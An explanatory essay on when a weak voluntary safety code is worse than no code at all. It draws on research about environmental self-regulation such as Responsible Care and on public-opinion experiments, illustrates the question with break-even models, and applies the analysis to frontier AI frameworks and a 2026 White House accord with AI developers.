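# When a weak voluntary safety standard is worse than having none

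## What is a voluntary safety standard, and when would a weak one be worse than none?

A voluntary safety standard, or voluntary code, is a set of rules that companies adopt without being legally required to. Companies draw up these codes alone, through an industry body or by agreement with a government, and they cover subjects such as chemical leaks, salmonella in eggs and the testing of artificial intelligence (AI) models. Environmental policy has the most of them. *The Use of Voluntary Approaches for Environmental Policymaking in the U.S.* (Brouhle, Griffiths and Wolverton, 2004) reports more than 50 programmes at the US federal level alone. *Voluntary Approaches for Environmental Protection in the European Union* (Börkey and Lévêque, 1998) cites a mid-1990s inventory of over 300 agreements between governments and industry in Europe.

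Many codes appear when an industry expects regulation. *Designing Self- and Co-Regulation Initiatives* (McEntaggart, Etienne and Uddin, 2019), a literature review for the British government, found that companies can be moved to regulate themselves when they believe government may legislate. Regulatory threat is the chance, as companies see it, that government will impose rules if they do not act. A code is weak if it asks for much less than a feasible law would, or if nobody can enforce it. Codes written under regulatory threat are awkward for people who campaign for stronger protection, because a weak one may prevent some harm now but also take the place of a law that would have prevented more.

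### Kinds of voluntary code

The loosest kind of voluntary safety standard is a company's own policy. In AI, the main example is the frontier AI framework, a developer's published policy on how it tests its most capable models for severe risks and what it does when it finds them. Unless a law requires otherwise, the company writes the rules, judges whether it has followed them and can change them at any time.

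An industry code applies common rules to many companies, usually through a trade association. Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, began in Canada in 1984, when a run of major accidents had made new legislation likely. The Canadian association added codes of practice in 1986 and outside assessment of each plant in 1993. It could expel members who did not comply, though by 1998 it had expelled none. French chemical companies adopted the programme in 1990, when there had been no recent accident and no new law was likely. Their version only recommended the codes of practice and relied on companies' own reports. Börkey and Lévêque attribute the difference to pressure from the authorities and the public. They regard the Canadian version as an exception, because most industry codes they reviewed set no measurable targets and had no monitoring or sanctions.

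In a negotiated agreement, government and industry settle the content together. Some of these agreements are legally binding. In a sample that Börkey and Lévêque cite, 90% of Dutch agreements were, but only 2% of German ones. The most prominent AI example is the accord that President Trump and the leaders of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI) signed on September 29, 2026. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that its formal name is the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The companies promised internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to read the auditors' reports, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. In December they agreed to hire the auditors by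 the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

In third-party certification, an outside body checks compliance. Egg producers who use the British Lion mark, for instance, must vaccinate against salmonella and undergo regular independent audits. Certification can be added to any other kind of code, and its value depends on the checker. McEntaggart and colleagues summarise research that found auditors were more lenient when the audited company paid them directly, when they faced more competition and when they had worked with the company for a long time. The AI accord is vulnerable to at least the first problem, since each company hires its own auditor.

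All of these differ from co-regulation, in which industry writes or applies the rules while a public body approves, supervises or enforces them. Definitions vary. The European Parliament's *Better law making. Interinstitutional agreement* (2003) reserves the word for cases where a law sets the objectives and entrusts private parties with reaching them. McEntaggart and colleagues use a broader classification that also includes codes a public authority merely encourages or endorses. Dutch environmental agreements became co-regulation as they were carried out. Industry and government negotiated the targets, then licensing authorities approved each company's plan and wrote the targets into its operating licence. The AI accord involves no such approval or licensing, and neither do the other arrangements that *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI systems in use, classes as self-regulation.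 These include company scaling policies and the commitments that developers made to the White House in 2023. Their participants set the standards, and enforcement depends on reputation, contracts and pressure between companies.

### Worse than what?

Whether a code is worse than none depends on what would have happened without it, including what law would have passed and when. Almost any weak code looks poor compared with an ideal law and tolerable compared with nobody doing anything, but neither comparison shows whether it is worse than none.

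We can rarely tell from events what would have happened without a weak standard. In Britain, after public concern that the companies that own pubs were taking advantage of their tenants, the government encouraged the companies to regulate themselves. They missed a deadline, got another chance and again made no progress, and a statutory code followed in 2016. The failed code may have delayed a law that Parliament could have passed years earlier, or ministers may have been persuaded to legislate only because it failed. The dates that McEntaggart and colleagues give are consistent with both explanations.

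It is just as uncertain what would have happened without the AI accord. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in the month it was signed (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). That suggests a federal law was not close, and that the accord therefore displaced little in the short run. But bills can pass without being fast-tracked, and legislatures other than Congress can act. Florida was meanwhile trying to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails.

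Likewise, a code's benefit includes only what companies would not have done without it. In 1996, German industry promised to cut its energy use per unit of output by 20% between 1990 and 2005. Critics cited by Börkey and Lévêque calculated that the pledge implied an improvement of 1.2% a year, whereas efficiency had improved by 1.8% a year from 1970 to 1993. The earlier period included two oil shocks, so it may overstate what would have happened without the pledge. Still, the pledge may have added very little, and in return the government shelved planned rules on waste heat and energy audits.

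### Delay, ceiling and ratchet

That German bargain is an example of delay, in which a code postpones a stronger law or makes it less likely. Economists often call this preemption, but lawyers use that word for a national law that bars states or other lower governments from making their own rules on the same matter. It is therefore safer to call the effect of a code "forestalling" and the effect of a law "legal preemption". Negotiated agreements usually build in delay, because the government agrees not to legislate unless industry misses the target. Codes can also reduce support for regulation. In the experiments in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018), modest voluntary programmes made voters, activists and officials less inclined to seek strict regulation. In a formal model by Egorov and Harstad (2017), the mere possibility of self-regulation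 leads to delays.

A code may instead act as a ceiling on how strict later rules can be, in law or in political practice. The law is then passed on time but requires less, perhaps because legislators copy the code's wording or treat its level as the most that industry can bear. The German government partly did this when it promised to try to make the industry's commitments count at the European level too.

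In the hopeful case, a code tightens step by step or turns into binding law. Canadian Responsible Care tightened, and the Dutch agreements ended up in licences. *Public and Private Interests in Global Regulation*, a book chapter on corporate codes, notes that some agreements help build consensus for more specific regulation later. The AI accord includes the remark that "it may make sense to codify these steps", but does not commit anyone to doing so. Two studies in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* suggest that when companies announce a change in their practices, public support for a law requiring it can rise, though the effect varied with people's politics. However, public support does not guarantee that a legislature will act, and neither these studies nor the experiments of Malhotra and colleagues can show how much sooner or later a given law will pass.

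### A break-even calculation

A simple model shows how much good a code must do to make up for delaying a law. The model is illustrative, its numbers are invented, and it comes from none of the works above. Suppose a code yields a benefit of c a year until a law replaces it, and the law then yields L a year permanently. The law arrives at a yearly rate of λ₀ without the code and λ₁ with it; a rate of 20% means an average wait of five years. Future benefits are discounted at a rate of r.

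On the day it arrives, the law is worth L/r. Discounting over the uncertain wait multiplies that sum by λ/(r + λ). The code pays c a year over the same wait, which is worth c/(r + λ₁) today. The two totals are therefore:

Without the code: (L/r) × λ₀/(r + λ₀)

With the code: c/(r + λ₁) + (L/r) × λ₁/(r + λ₁)

The code is worse than none when the total with it is the smaller one, which simplifies to:

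c/L < (λ₀ − λ₁)/(r + λ₀)

The right-hand side is the break-even share, the fraction of the law's yearly benefit that the code must deliver to make up for the delay.

If r = 5%, λ₀ = 20% and the law is worth 100 a year, the prospect of the law is worth 1,600 today without a code. If a code cuts the law's yearly rate of passage to 10%, the average wait doubles to ten years and the prospect falls to about 1,333. To make up the 267 difference, the code must yield 40 a year, or 40% of what the law would, which few weak codes could do. If the code cuts the rate only to 18%, the average wait grows by about seven months and the code needs to yield only 8% of what the law would.

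Suppose the code acts as a ceiling, causing no delay but making the eventual law one tenth weaker. The break-even share is then the weakening multiplied by λ₀/r, or 0.1 × 0.20/0.05, which is again 40%. This loss is smaller than the loss from doubling the wait (160 against 267 in today's terms), but the code has an average of only five years to make up for it, compared with ten. The result depends heavily on the weakness being permanent. If legislators had a 10% chance each year of restoring the law to full strength, the break-even share would fall to about 13%.

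| What the code does to the law | Average wait for the law | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts the yearly rate from 20% to 18% | 5.6 years | 8% |
| Cuts the yearly rate to 10% | 10 years | 40% |
| Prevents the law altogether | No law | 80% |
| No delay, but a law one tenth weaker | 5 years | 40% |
| Raises the yearly rate to 25% | 4 years | Below zero |
| Raises the yearly rate to 25%, with a law one tenth weaker | 4 years | 30% |

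If the code speeds up a full-strength law, the break-even share is negative, and a code that does any good is better than none. But as the last row shows, a code that brings a law forward by a year on average can still do net harm if the law is permanently weaker.

The break-even share also depends on how likely the law was without the code. If the code halves the yearly rate from 2% to 1%, the break-even share is 14%, compared with 40% if it halves the rate from 20%. This fits with the magazine Resources (2007), which recommends voluntary programmes where mandatory ones lack support or would take a long time to put in place. The benefit c depends on both how many companies join and how much each one changes. McEntaggart and colleagues point out that small improvements by many companies can be worth more than large ones by a few, so a code with low demands does not necessarily have a low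 c.

### What the model leaves out

The model adds up years as if a good year later could offset a bad one now. That assumption fails when harm is irreversible, because a law that arrives after a catastrophe cannot undo it. Irreversible harm makes delaying a law worse, but it also makes going without protection in the meantime worse. A code that prevented even one catastrophe before any law could have arrived might justify a long delay. Whether a weak code could do this depends on whether it addresses severe risks at all or only ordinary ones.

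False reassurance can push c below zero. Customers or officials who believe that a code protects them may take risks they would otherwise avoid. Börkey and Lévêque found that industry codes generally lacked credibility with the public, which limits this danger, but endorsement by a respected outside group could remove that limit. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) describes a related effect in a model of mandatory rules. One company builds a general AI model and another adapts it for a particular use. If a weak legal minimum binds only the company that adapts the model, the original developer can cut its own safety work, knowing that the other company must make up the difference. The product can then end up only as safe as the legal minimum, when it would have been safer with no rule. A voluntary code could have the same effect if the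 developer trusts others to comply, but that trust is less likely without penalties. A code that backfired this way would be worse than none even if it did not delay the law.

Regulators also learn from codes, for example which tests work and what companies can afford. Bryden et al. (2013), who reviewed 47 studies of voluntary agreements between government and business, note that governments may use the experience to develop later legislation. In the model, this would raise L. With the figures above, if a code doubled the wait to ten years and did no other good, it would have to make the eventual law one fifth better to break even. A code under which companies disclose little probably wouldn't improve the law that much.

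## Can a weak code hold back a stronger law?

The break-even calculation assumes that a code delays or weakens a law. Economists have built several models of how this could happen, and the results are more favorable to weak codes than one might expect. In one of the earliest models, a code that prevents a stronger law can leave everybody better off, including the people the law would have protected. That result depends on people judging the code correctly, companies keeping their word and those at risk having a say. Survey experiments testing part of the first condition have produced conflicting results.

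### Making a campaign not worth its cost

Political action takes effort. People who want a law must learn about the problem, find each other, raise money and lobby, and they will only do so if they expect the law to be worth more to them than all this costs. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, built a model around this cost. It has three steps:

1. Companies decide how far to restrain themselves.
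2. Citizens see what the companies have done and decide whether to pay the cost of organising.
3. If citizens organise, they and the companies compete to influence the government, which can require further restraint. If citizens do not organise, no law passes.

Suppose a law would be worth 100 to citizens, and organising to get it would cost them 30. (The numbers in this and the other worked examples below are invented.) If companies offer a code worth 50, citizens can gain another 50 by campaigning, which is more than the campaign would cost, so they campaign. If companies offer 70, a campaign would gain citizens only the 30 it cost them, so it is not worth starting. Companies therefore offer 70 and no more. They avoid the last and usually most expensive part of what the law would have required, and they save what they would have spent on lobbying. Companies here deter citizens from campaigning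 by making them better off, whereas a company usually deters a rival from entering its market by making entry less profitable.

The strength of the code depends on the cost of organising. If organising cost 90, a code worth 10 would be enough to prevent a campaign. If it cost more than 100, companies would face no threat and would offer nothing. If it cost almost nothing, companies would have to offer nearly everything the law would require, and they might prefer to lobby and risk losing. Maxwell and colleagues also studied releases of toxic chemicals in the United States, using membership of conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation. Companies cut their releases as membership grew. This supports the first step of the model, in which companies respond to a threat, but it does not show that a law would have passed if they had done nothing.

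In the example, the code requires 30% less than the law would and prevents the law from passing, yet nobody loses. Citizens end up with 70 either way, since the law would have brought them 100 less the 30 they spent on getting it. Companies are better off, or they would not have offered the code. Citizens know what the code is worth and could still campaign for the law, so they would have done so if the code left them worse off. The break-even formula leaves out the cost of campaigning, so it overstates the damage from a code wherever a law would take an expensive campaign to win.

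### What a threat can buy

Segerson and Miceli's *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998) models a regulator who bargains directly with a polluter. If the talks fail, the legislature imposes a law with some fixed probability. Each side therefore compares the proposed agreement with what it could expect if the talks failed.

Suppose a law would make a factory cut its emissions by 100 tonnes at a cost of 100, and has a 40% chance of passing. The factory's expected cost from the law is 40. If costs rise with the square of the cut, the factory will agree to cut at most 63 tonnes, which would also cost it 40. A regulator who cares only about tonnes expects an average cut of 40 tonnes from the law and will accept no less. Any agreement between 40 and 63 tonnes therefore suits both sides. The factory is willing to go above 40 because a certain cut of 40 tonnes costs it less than a 40% chance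 of having to cut 100. Bargaining power determines where in the range they settle. The cut will be 63 tonnes if the regulator can make a final offer, and 40 if the factory can.

All of these agreements look weak compared with the law, but none is worse than no agreement. If the chance of a law falls to 10%, the range drops to between 10 and 32 tonnes, and even the best available code looks weak. Segerson and Miceli (1997) note in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* that a code can also cost companies less than a law that achieves the same thing, because it leaves them freer to choose their methods. That lower cost widens the range of possible deals.

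A weak code may therefore result from a weak threat. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon, 2000) models programmes in which government offers companies some technical help and good publicity for meeting environmental goals. In the model, governments may use these programmes because political opposition has already made a pollution tax impossible. That opposition would then explain both the weak codes and the missing laws, but someone who found the two in the same places could easily conclude that the codes had kept the laws out.

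### Promises that nobody can enforce

Most codes have no legal force, and if a company defaults, the regulator's only sanction is to go to the legislature. Glachant (2007) studied this situation in *Non-Binding Voluntary Agreements*. A company that breaks its promise gets the law later instead of now, and the delay makes the law less costly to the company. An earlier version, Glachant (2004), *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement*, concludes that the company will sign any agreement, however demanding, because it can default and still gain from the delay, so its signature is no evidence that it intends to comply.

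Whether it does comply depends on the law it would otherwise face, and lobbying weakens that law. In the 2004 version, legislators give a weight w to public welfare and the remaining weight, 1 − w, to campaign contributions from the polluter. If costs again rise with the square of the cut, the law requires a fraction w of the ideal cut. The company's total cost under the law, including its contributions, is then w times the cost of making the ideal cut. If it defaults, it pays that cost later, so it multiplies the amount by a discount factor d, which is below one. It keeps its promise only if complying is cheaper:

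Cost of the promised cut ≤ d × w × cost of the ideal cut

Because costs rise with the square of the cut, the largest promise the company will keep is a fraction √(d × w) of the ideal. The law achieves a fraction w, so the code can do better than the law only if d is greater than w.

| Weight on public welfare (w) | Discount factor (d) | Cut required by law, as share of ideal | Largest promise the company keeps |
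|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 25% | 47% |
| 0.25 | 0.2 | 25% | 22% |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 80% | 85% |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 80% | 63% |

For a company that discounts the future at 10% a year, d is about 0.9 if the law follows within a year of the company breaking its promise, and about 0.5 if the law takes seven years. So when a legislature reacts slowly to broken promises, companies promise less or make promises they do not mean to keep.

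The regulator also does not know d, so a demanding agreement risks default and lost time, while a modest one is safer but achieves less. In the published version, Glachant concludes that non-binding agreements can improve on legislation when lobbying is very effective and neither side discounts the future heavily. An unenforceable code therefore does best where the law would have been poor anyway. It does worst in a country whose legislature would have passed a good law but would take years to return to the subject after a default.

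### The wait for companies to act

The prospect of a voluntary code can delay a law even before the code is written. Egorov and Harstad (2015), in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, modelled a government and a company that both prefer self-regulation to state regulation because it saves administrative costs and red tape. The company would most like to do nothing. The government will hold off if it expects the company to act soon, but the company will act only if it expects the government to step in. Neither can settle on a predictable plan, so each acts at an uncertain time, and the public is unprotected until one of them does.

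Suppose self-regulation would be worth 100 a year to the government and public regulation only 80, because running it costs 20. For the company, self-regulation would cost 10 a year and public regulation 15. With a discount rate of 5%, in each year that neither has acted, the company has roughly a 20% chance of starting to regulate itself and the government roughly a 10% chance of stepping in. On average, more than three years pass before either acts. If self-regulation were impossible, the government would regulate on the first day.

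The government ends up exactly as well off as if it had regulated at once, because the delay cancels out everything it hoped to save on administration. Activists get the same benefit from either kind of regulation and pay for neither, so waiting only makes them worse off, by about 14% with these numbers. If the administrative cost of public regulation doubles to 40, the government can tolerate a slower company, and the average wait rises to almost six years. The chance that the wait ends in public regulation also rises, from a third to more than half, even though it has become more expensive to run.

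In this model, the effect of a boycott depends on whether a government is ready to act. If no government is, a boycott is a contest of endurance, and a company may regulate itself to end the boycott or prevent it. Egorov and Harstad give the example of Shell, which planned in 1995 to sink Brent Spar, a disused oil storage platform. Sales at its German petrol stations fell by as much as 40% during a boycott, and it gave in after two months of protests. If a government is ready to act, a boycott makes public regulation more likely instead. Years of boycotts over the marketing of infant formula produced no credible voluntary action from Nestlé, but they led governments to intervene, and in 2003 India effectively banned the company's promotions of breast-milk substitutes. In the version published in 2017, Egorov and Harstad write that private campaigns and self-regulation benefit activists when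 no regulator is active, and companies when one is.

This kind of delay can occur whenever a government thinks industry might act, even if no one has signed or endorsed a code. Advocates who refuse to support a particular code will not end the delay unless they also persuade the government to stop waiting.

### When a forestalled law is a real loss

A code can be worse than none only if at least one of the assumptions that protect citizens in the first model fails. The numbers from that example show how much each assumption matters.

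Citizens may overrate the code. The companies had to offer 70 because citizens could tell what the code was worth. If a code worth 40 looks like one worth 70, the companies offer 40, citizens don't campaign, and they end up 30 worse off than if they had. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) warns that an AI company's public pledge can create an illusion of significant action when the company has changed nothing. Overrating also gives companies a reason to spend money on how the code looks instead of what it contains.

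The threat may pass, because organising is often easiest just after an accident, when the press is interested and people are angry. Suppose it costs 30 in that year and 90 in any later year. Companies offer a code worth 70 in the first year, then cut it to 10, which is enough to prevent a campaign once organising costs 90. If citizens had campaigned in the first year, they would still have a law. Breaking the promise is therefore worse here than in Glachant's model, where the regulator can still return to the same legislature and obtain the same law.

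A weak code can also block a stronger law when the people harmed are not the ones who decide whether to campaign. Suppose the law is worth 100, with 40 going to people who can organise and 60 to people who cannot, perhaps because they live abroad or have not been born. If a campaign costs 30, the first group would gain 10 from it after that cost. A code worth 10 to them therefore prevents the campaign, even if it is worth nothing to anyone else. Society gets 10 instead of the 70 the law would have brought after the cost of the campaign, even though no one is deceived and no company breaks a promise.

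Repeated default and the exclusion of those at risk can be traced in the history of particular industries. Overrating is an error in people's judgment, so experiments are a better way to look for it.

### Do voluntary programmes reduce demand for regulation?

Experiments by Malhotra and colleagues are the most direct evidence that a modest code can hold back a stronger law. The researchers studied three groups that often demand environmental regulation: voters, government officials and activists, whom they reached with help from Audubon, an American bird conservation organisation. Participants said how strongly they supported a strict rule, such as a ban on plastic packaging for food and drink, then read about companies regulating themselves, and then rated their support again (Malhotra 2019).

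The voluntary programmes varied in depth and breadth. In the packaging example, a shallow programme meant containers with 30% recycled content and a deep one meant 70%. A narrow programme covered half the companies in the industry and a broad one covered all of them. Malhotra and colleagues then simulated how often the supporters of regulation would prevail. Without self-regulation, they prevailed in 68% of cases. A broad and deep programme cut this to 4%, and even a broad but shallow one cut it to 16%. Narrow programmes made only a slight difference, whatever their depth.

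These percentages describe simulated victories, not changes in opinion. When one side must win, a moderate shift in opinion can reverse many outcomes. It is also somewhat unclear how strictly the effect depends on broad participation. In the abstract of a 2017 working paper, Malhotra and colleagues reported the effect "only when nearly all companies" joined, but in the published article they reported that the effects were strongest when all companies did. In both versions, a few companies acting alone do little to reduce demand for a law.

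Simple arithmetic suggests that participants did overrate the broad programmes. If companies are equal in size and those outside the programme use no recycled plastic, a deep programme covering half the industry produces packaging with an average of 35% recycled content, while a shallow one covering the whole industry produces 30%. The broad programme achieves slightly less, but it reduced support for a ban far more. Participants may have had a good reason for this, since a law's particular advantage is that it applies to every company, and a programme that every company has joined already does that. Malhotra offers a similar explanation. But this response also means that the cheapest way for an industry to forestall regulation is to get every company to promise very little.

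It is hard for companies to hold back a stronger law with a weak code, because a company that stays out of the programme avoids regulation just as those that join do. It is easier in an industry with few companies. The AI accord of September 2026 needed only six signatures to cover many of the leading American developers, so it is more like the broad programmes in the experiment than the narrow ones.

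In *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?*, Kim, Macey and Underhill (2023) rigorously tested these findings. (ESG, short for environmental, social and governance, is the usual label for corporate responsibility programmes.) They ran two preregistered experiments with more than 2,800 participants, chosen to be representative of the US population, and used real corporate promises and the kinds of law legislatures were debating.

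The first experiment concerned Coca-Cola's pledges on plastic waste and bills that would require refundable deposits on bottles. Some participants read about the pledges and others did not. Some also learned that the company supported or opposed such a bill. The pledges had no statistically significant effect on support for the bills. They made participants see Coca-Cola as more moral and credible, but did not make the company more persuasive when it took a position on a bill.

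For the second experiment, Kim and colleagues chose conditions in which opinions should be easy to move. The subject was neonicotinoids, insecticides that harm bees. Fewer people have firm views on them, and Malhotra and colleagues had found their largest effect on this subject. Participants read about Walmart's efforts to limit these insecticides, including praise from Friends of the Earth, an environmental group. Every participant also read arguments against regulation. Support for regulation rose by about 3 points out of 100 when the researchers compared separate groups, and by about 5 points when they asked the same people before and after.

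Answers to further questions suggested two opposing effects. People who read about Walmart thought the problem was already being solved, a belief associated with less support for regulation. But they also thought Walmart was less likely to oppose a law, which was associated with more support. The net effect could easily differ for another company or issue. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of an advocacy group's approval, because participants read about it together with Walmart's actions.

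Coca-Cola and Walmart are single companies, so these results are consistent with the finding that narrow programmes have little effect. But Kim and colleagues also repeated the version where a whole industry takes part, and their results contradicted the original finding. They found no effect in the full sample. Among participants who passed a check that they had taken in the information, support fell by less than 2 points out of 100, and the result was only marginally significant. A drop that small is far from enough to routinely defeat laws that would otherwise pass.

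Before running the two studies in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, David Dana and Janice Nadler reasoned that corporate action might lower support for a law by suggesting that the problem is under control, or raise it by drawing attention to a problem that needs a law. They found that it raised support. Kim and colleagues describe the increase as moderate and strongest among conservatives, who may take a company's decision as a sign that a measure is reasonable.

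The two sets of findings may differ because the studies asked about different laws. Dana and Nadler asked about laws that would require what companies had already started to do, such as selling cage-free eggs. Malhotra and colleagues asked about laws that went much further than the voluntary programmes. Both could be right if a code makes a law at its own level more acceptable but makes a stricter law seem unnecessary. Advocates would then get a law matching the code sooner but find it harder to ask for a stricter one. The Walmart experiment counts somewhat against this explanation, because the laws it covered included a full ban on the insecticides and support still rose overall.

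Swiss research suggests that credibility also matters. Kolcava, Rudolph and Bernauer (2020), in *Voluntary business initiatives can reduce public pressure for regulating firm behaviour abroad*, surveyed 1,564 people around a national referendum on how Swiss companies behave in other countries. About 60% initially supported state intervention. Learning about corporate self-regulation lowered that support, but only credible voluntary initiatives lowered it substantially. The people most at risk lived abroad and could not vote, so if Swiss voters felt reassured, other people bore the consequences.

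If people discount weak promises, an obviously weak code is not much of a threat to a law. A code that looks credible but achieves little is more dangerous, and auditors, government ceremonies and respected supporters can all help it look credible. Malhotra and colleagues are more pessimistic, since in their experiments even shallow programmes reduced support for a law when everyone joined. Neither study establishes how well people can tell a credible code from an empty one outside a survey, where they aren't given a summary of its terms.

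Exposing a weak code may not repair the damage either. Kolcava (2022), in *Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation*, showed 2,112 Swiss adults one of three texts about either plastic packaging or car emissions. One neutrally described parliamentary procedure. Another described companies' voluntary efforts, such as a promise by retailers to save at least 12,000 tonnes of plastic, almost 5% of the plastic waste of Swiss households. The third also accused the companies of greenwashing, or exaggerating their environmental record. The accusation made people think less of the companies' efforts and doubt that profits and environmental protection go together. But it changed their views on legislation only modestly, and people on the political right were more likely to respond.

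Advocates who support a code now should therefore not count on winning the public over to a law later by showing that the code has failed. They may do better to ask for the law in advance. NRP 73 (2021), the Swiss research programme to which this work belongs, reports that citizens are willing to give policymakers fairly strong mandates over voluntary schemes, including public reporting and early triggers for regulation.

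### From survey answers to laws

As of December 2026, no comparable experiment seems to have tested whether hearing about a voluntary AI code changes people's support for an AI law. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is the closest study. It asked people in seven countries to rate different designs for AI regulation, and even the less popular designs scored above the midpoint of a seven-point scale. People who saw AI as a high risk, or who knew more about it, supported regulation more, while trust in technology companies made no significant difference.

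This last finding gives a slight reason to doubt that reassurance from AI companies would weaken public demand for rules. But it is a correlation between attitudes, and people's general trust in an industry may not predict how they respond to a specific promise. People can also agree that AI needs regulation and still be indifferent to any particular bill. If a code does harm by making the stricter of two bills look excessive, asking people about regulation in general won't reveal it.

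The experiments assigned people at random, so when those who read about a code answer differently from those who did not, the text caused the difference. Historical comparisons can rarely establish this, because companies tend to adopt codes where people already want laws. But the experiments measure opinions given minutes after reading a short text, while companies can advertise a code for years and opponents can attack it for just as long. A laboratory effect of 2 points might fade within a week or grow with repetition.

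Changing public opinion is also only one way a code could prevent a law. Kim and colleagues note that their results provide little evidence on whether voluntary efforts make companies more credible when they lobby regulators directly. A legislator who wants to postpone a difficult vote can cite a code as the reason even if no voter has changed their mind. The study by Malhotra and colleagues comes closer to this kind of decision because it included officials, but they were answering a questionnaire, without lobbyists, party leaders or a crowded agenda to deal with.

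Activists may matter more than voters. In the model of Maxwell and colleagues, a law is lost when the people who would have campaigned for it decide not to, which can happen even if the polls don't change. The drop in support that Malhotra and colleagues found among activists is therefore especially important. Dana and Nadler describe a larger shift in recent years, in which many activists have turned from legislatures to companies, often because they consider federal legislation too slow or too easy to block. Each campaign for a corporate promise takes staff and money that could have gone into a campaign for a law, and surveys of the public would not detect this.

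There is no accepted way to convert points of public support into years of delay, so researchers have to estimate the delay from what governments did after their industries adopted codes.

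## What did voluntary environmental codes achieve?

Environmental codes provide the longest record for estimating what voluntary codes achieve, and many have good pollution data. A code's effect on harm is separate from its effect on later law. A code can fail to reduce pollution without delaying any law, or it can work well for years but leave no law in place when companies abandon it.

### Responsible Care and American pollution

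The American chemical industry adopted Responsible Care in October 1989, five years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. Most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so careful companies suffered for the mistakes of careless ones. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado point out in *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2013) that the industry also expected stricter regulation. The industry's trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, made Responsible Care a condition of membership.

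Members had to follow six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to have certain procedures and staff, but set no limits on emissions. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction" of waste and let each company decide how much. King and Lenox note that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Companies assessed their own progress every year. A member of the association's board called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a company for falling short.

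King and Lenox tested whether the programme worked using the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database of the toxic chemicals that factories release. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and estimated how much a factory would normally emit each year, based on its size and branch of the industry. Each factory's score was the difference between that estimate and its actual emissions. The data covered 3,606 factories from 1987 to 1996, and members of Responsible Care owned about a third of them.

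Companies with high emissions for their size and industry were more likely to be members, and members then improved more slowly than other companies. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, the gap in improvement was no longer statistically significant, but this test was weak because few companies joined or left during the period. King and Lenox are therefore cautious about saying that the programme slowed members' improvement, and more confident that it did not speed it up.

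The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the same years. Lenox attributed the progress mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). Progress sped up after 1990, but only among non-members. King and Lenox suggest the programme may have drawn attention to the companies outside it. If so, it did some good that would look like failure in a comparison of members with non-members.

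The comparison is also weakened because companies choose whether to join. A company that expects to have trouble cutting pollution may join to get help, and membership will then look like the cause of its slow progress. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, dealt with this by using the fact that a company joins with all its plants at once. In their example, local pressure over a plant in New Jersey might persuade Dow Chemical to join, which would also bring its Louisiana plant into the programme. That pressure would not directly change the Louisiana plant's emissions, so differences in membership that arise this way can show the effect of membership itself.

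In a 2013 study of 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Plants in the sample were cutting their pollution by about 4% a year on average, so the increase was equal to nearly four years of cuts. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. In an earlier draft, they found no reduction on average, and only some of their tests showed an increase, of 7–9%, in air pollution relative to plant size. They also assume that cleaning up one plant does not make it much cheaper to clean up another owned by the same company.

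A code could increase pollution by making companies harder to tell apart. King and Lenox compare membership to insurance, because a member accused of negligence can reply that it followed accepted industry practice. A member that faces less outside pressure may make less effort to reduce its pollution.

### Accidents, auditors and the law

Responsible Care did better on accidents, which it was created to prevent, than on pollution. In a companion study, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. A second method, which matched members with similar non-members, gave an estimate of only 0.66 accidents. Both estimates suggest a benefit, though it could be fairly small. The results for accidents and pollution may differ because an explosion destroys the company's own property, while most of the harm from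 routine emissions falls on the neighbours, so companies will use advice on preventing explosions even if nobody makes them.

King and Lenox thought the programme needed informed outsiders to check on members. In 2002 the association announced that independent auditors would certify every member, and companies had to complete their first audits by the end of 2007. King writes in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that a federal report said his work with Lenox had helped the programme to "achieve its promise".

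Later results do not support that. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 plants inside and outside the programme from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on the number or severity of accidents at 1,136 facilities. These studies cannot rule out a small improvement. But the auditors were checking whether a company had a system for managing its environmental goals, and even a company with modest goals can have an excellent system.

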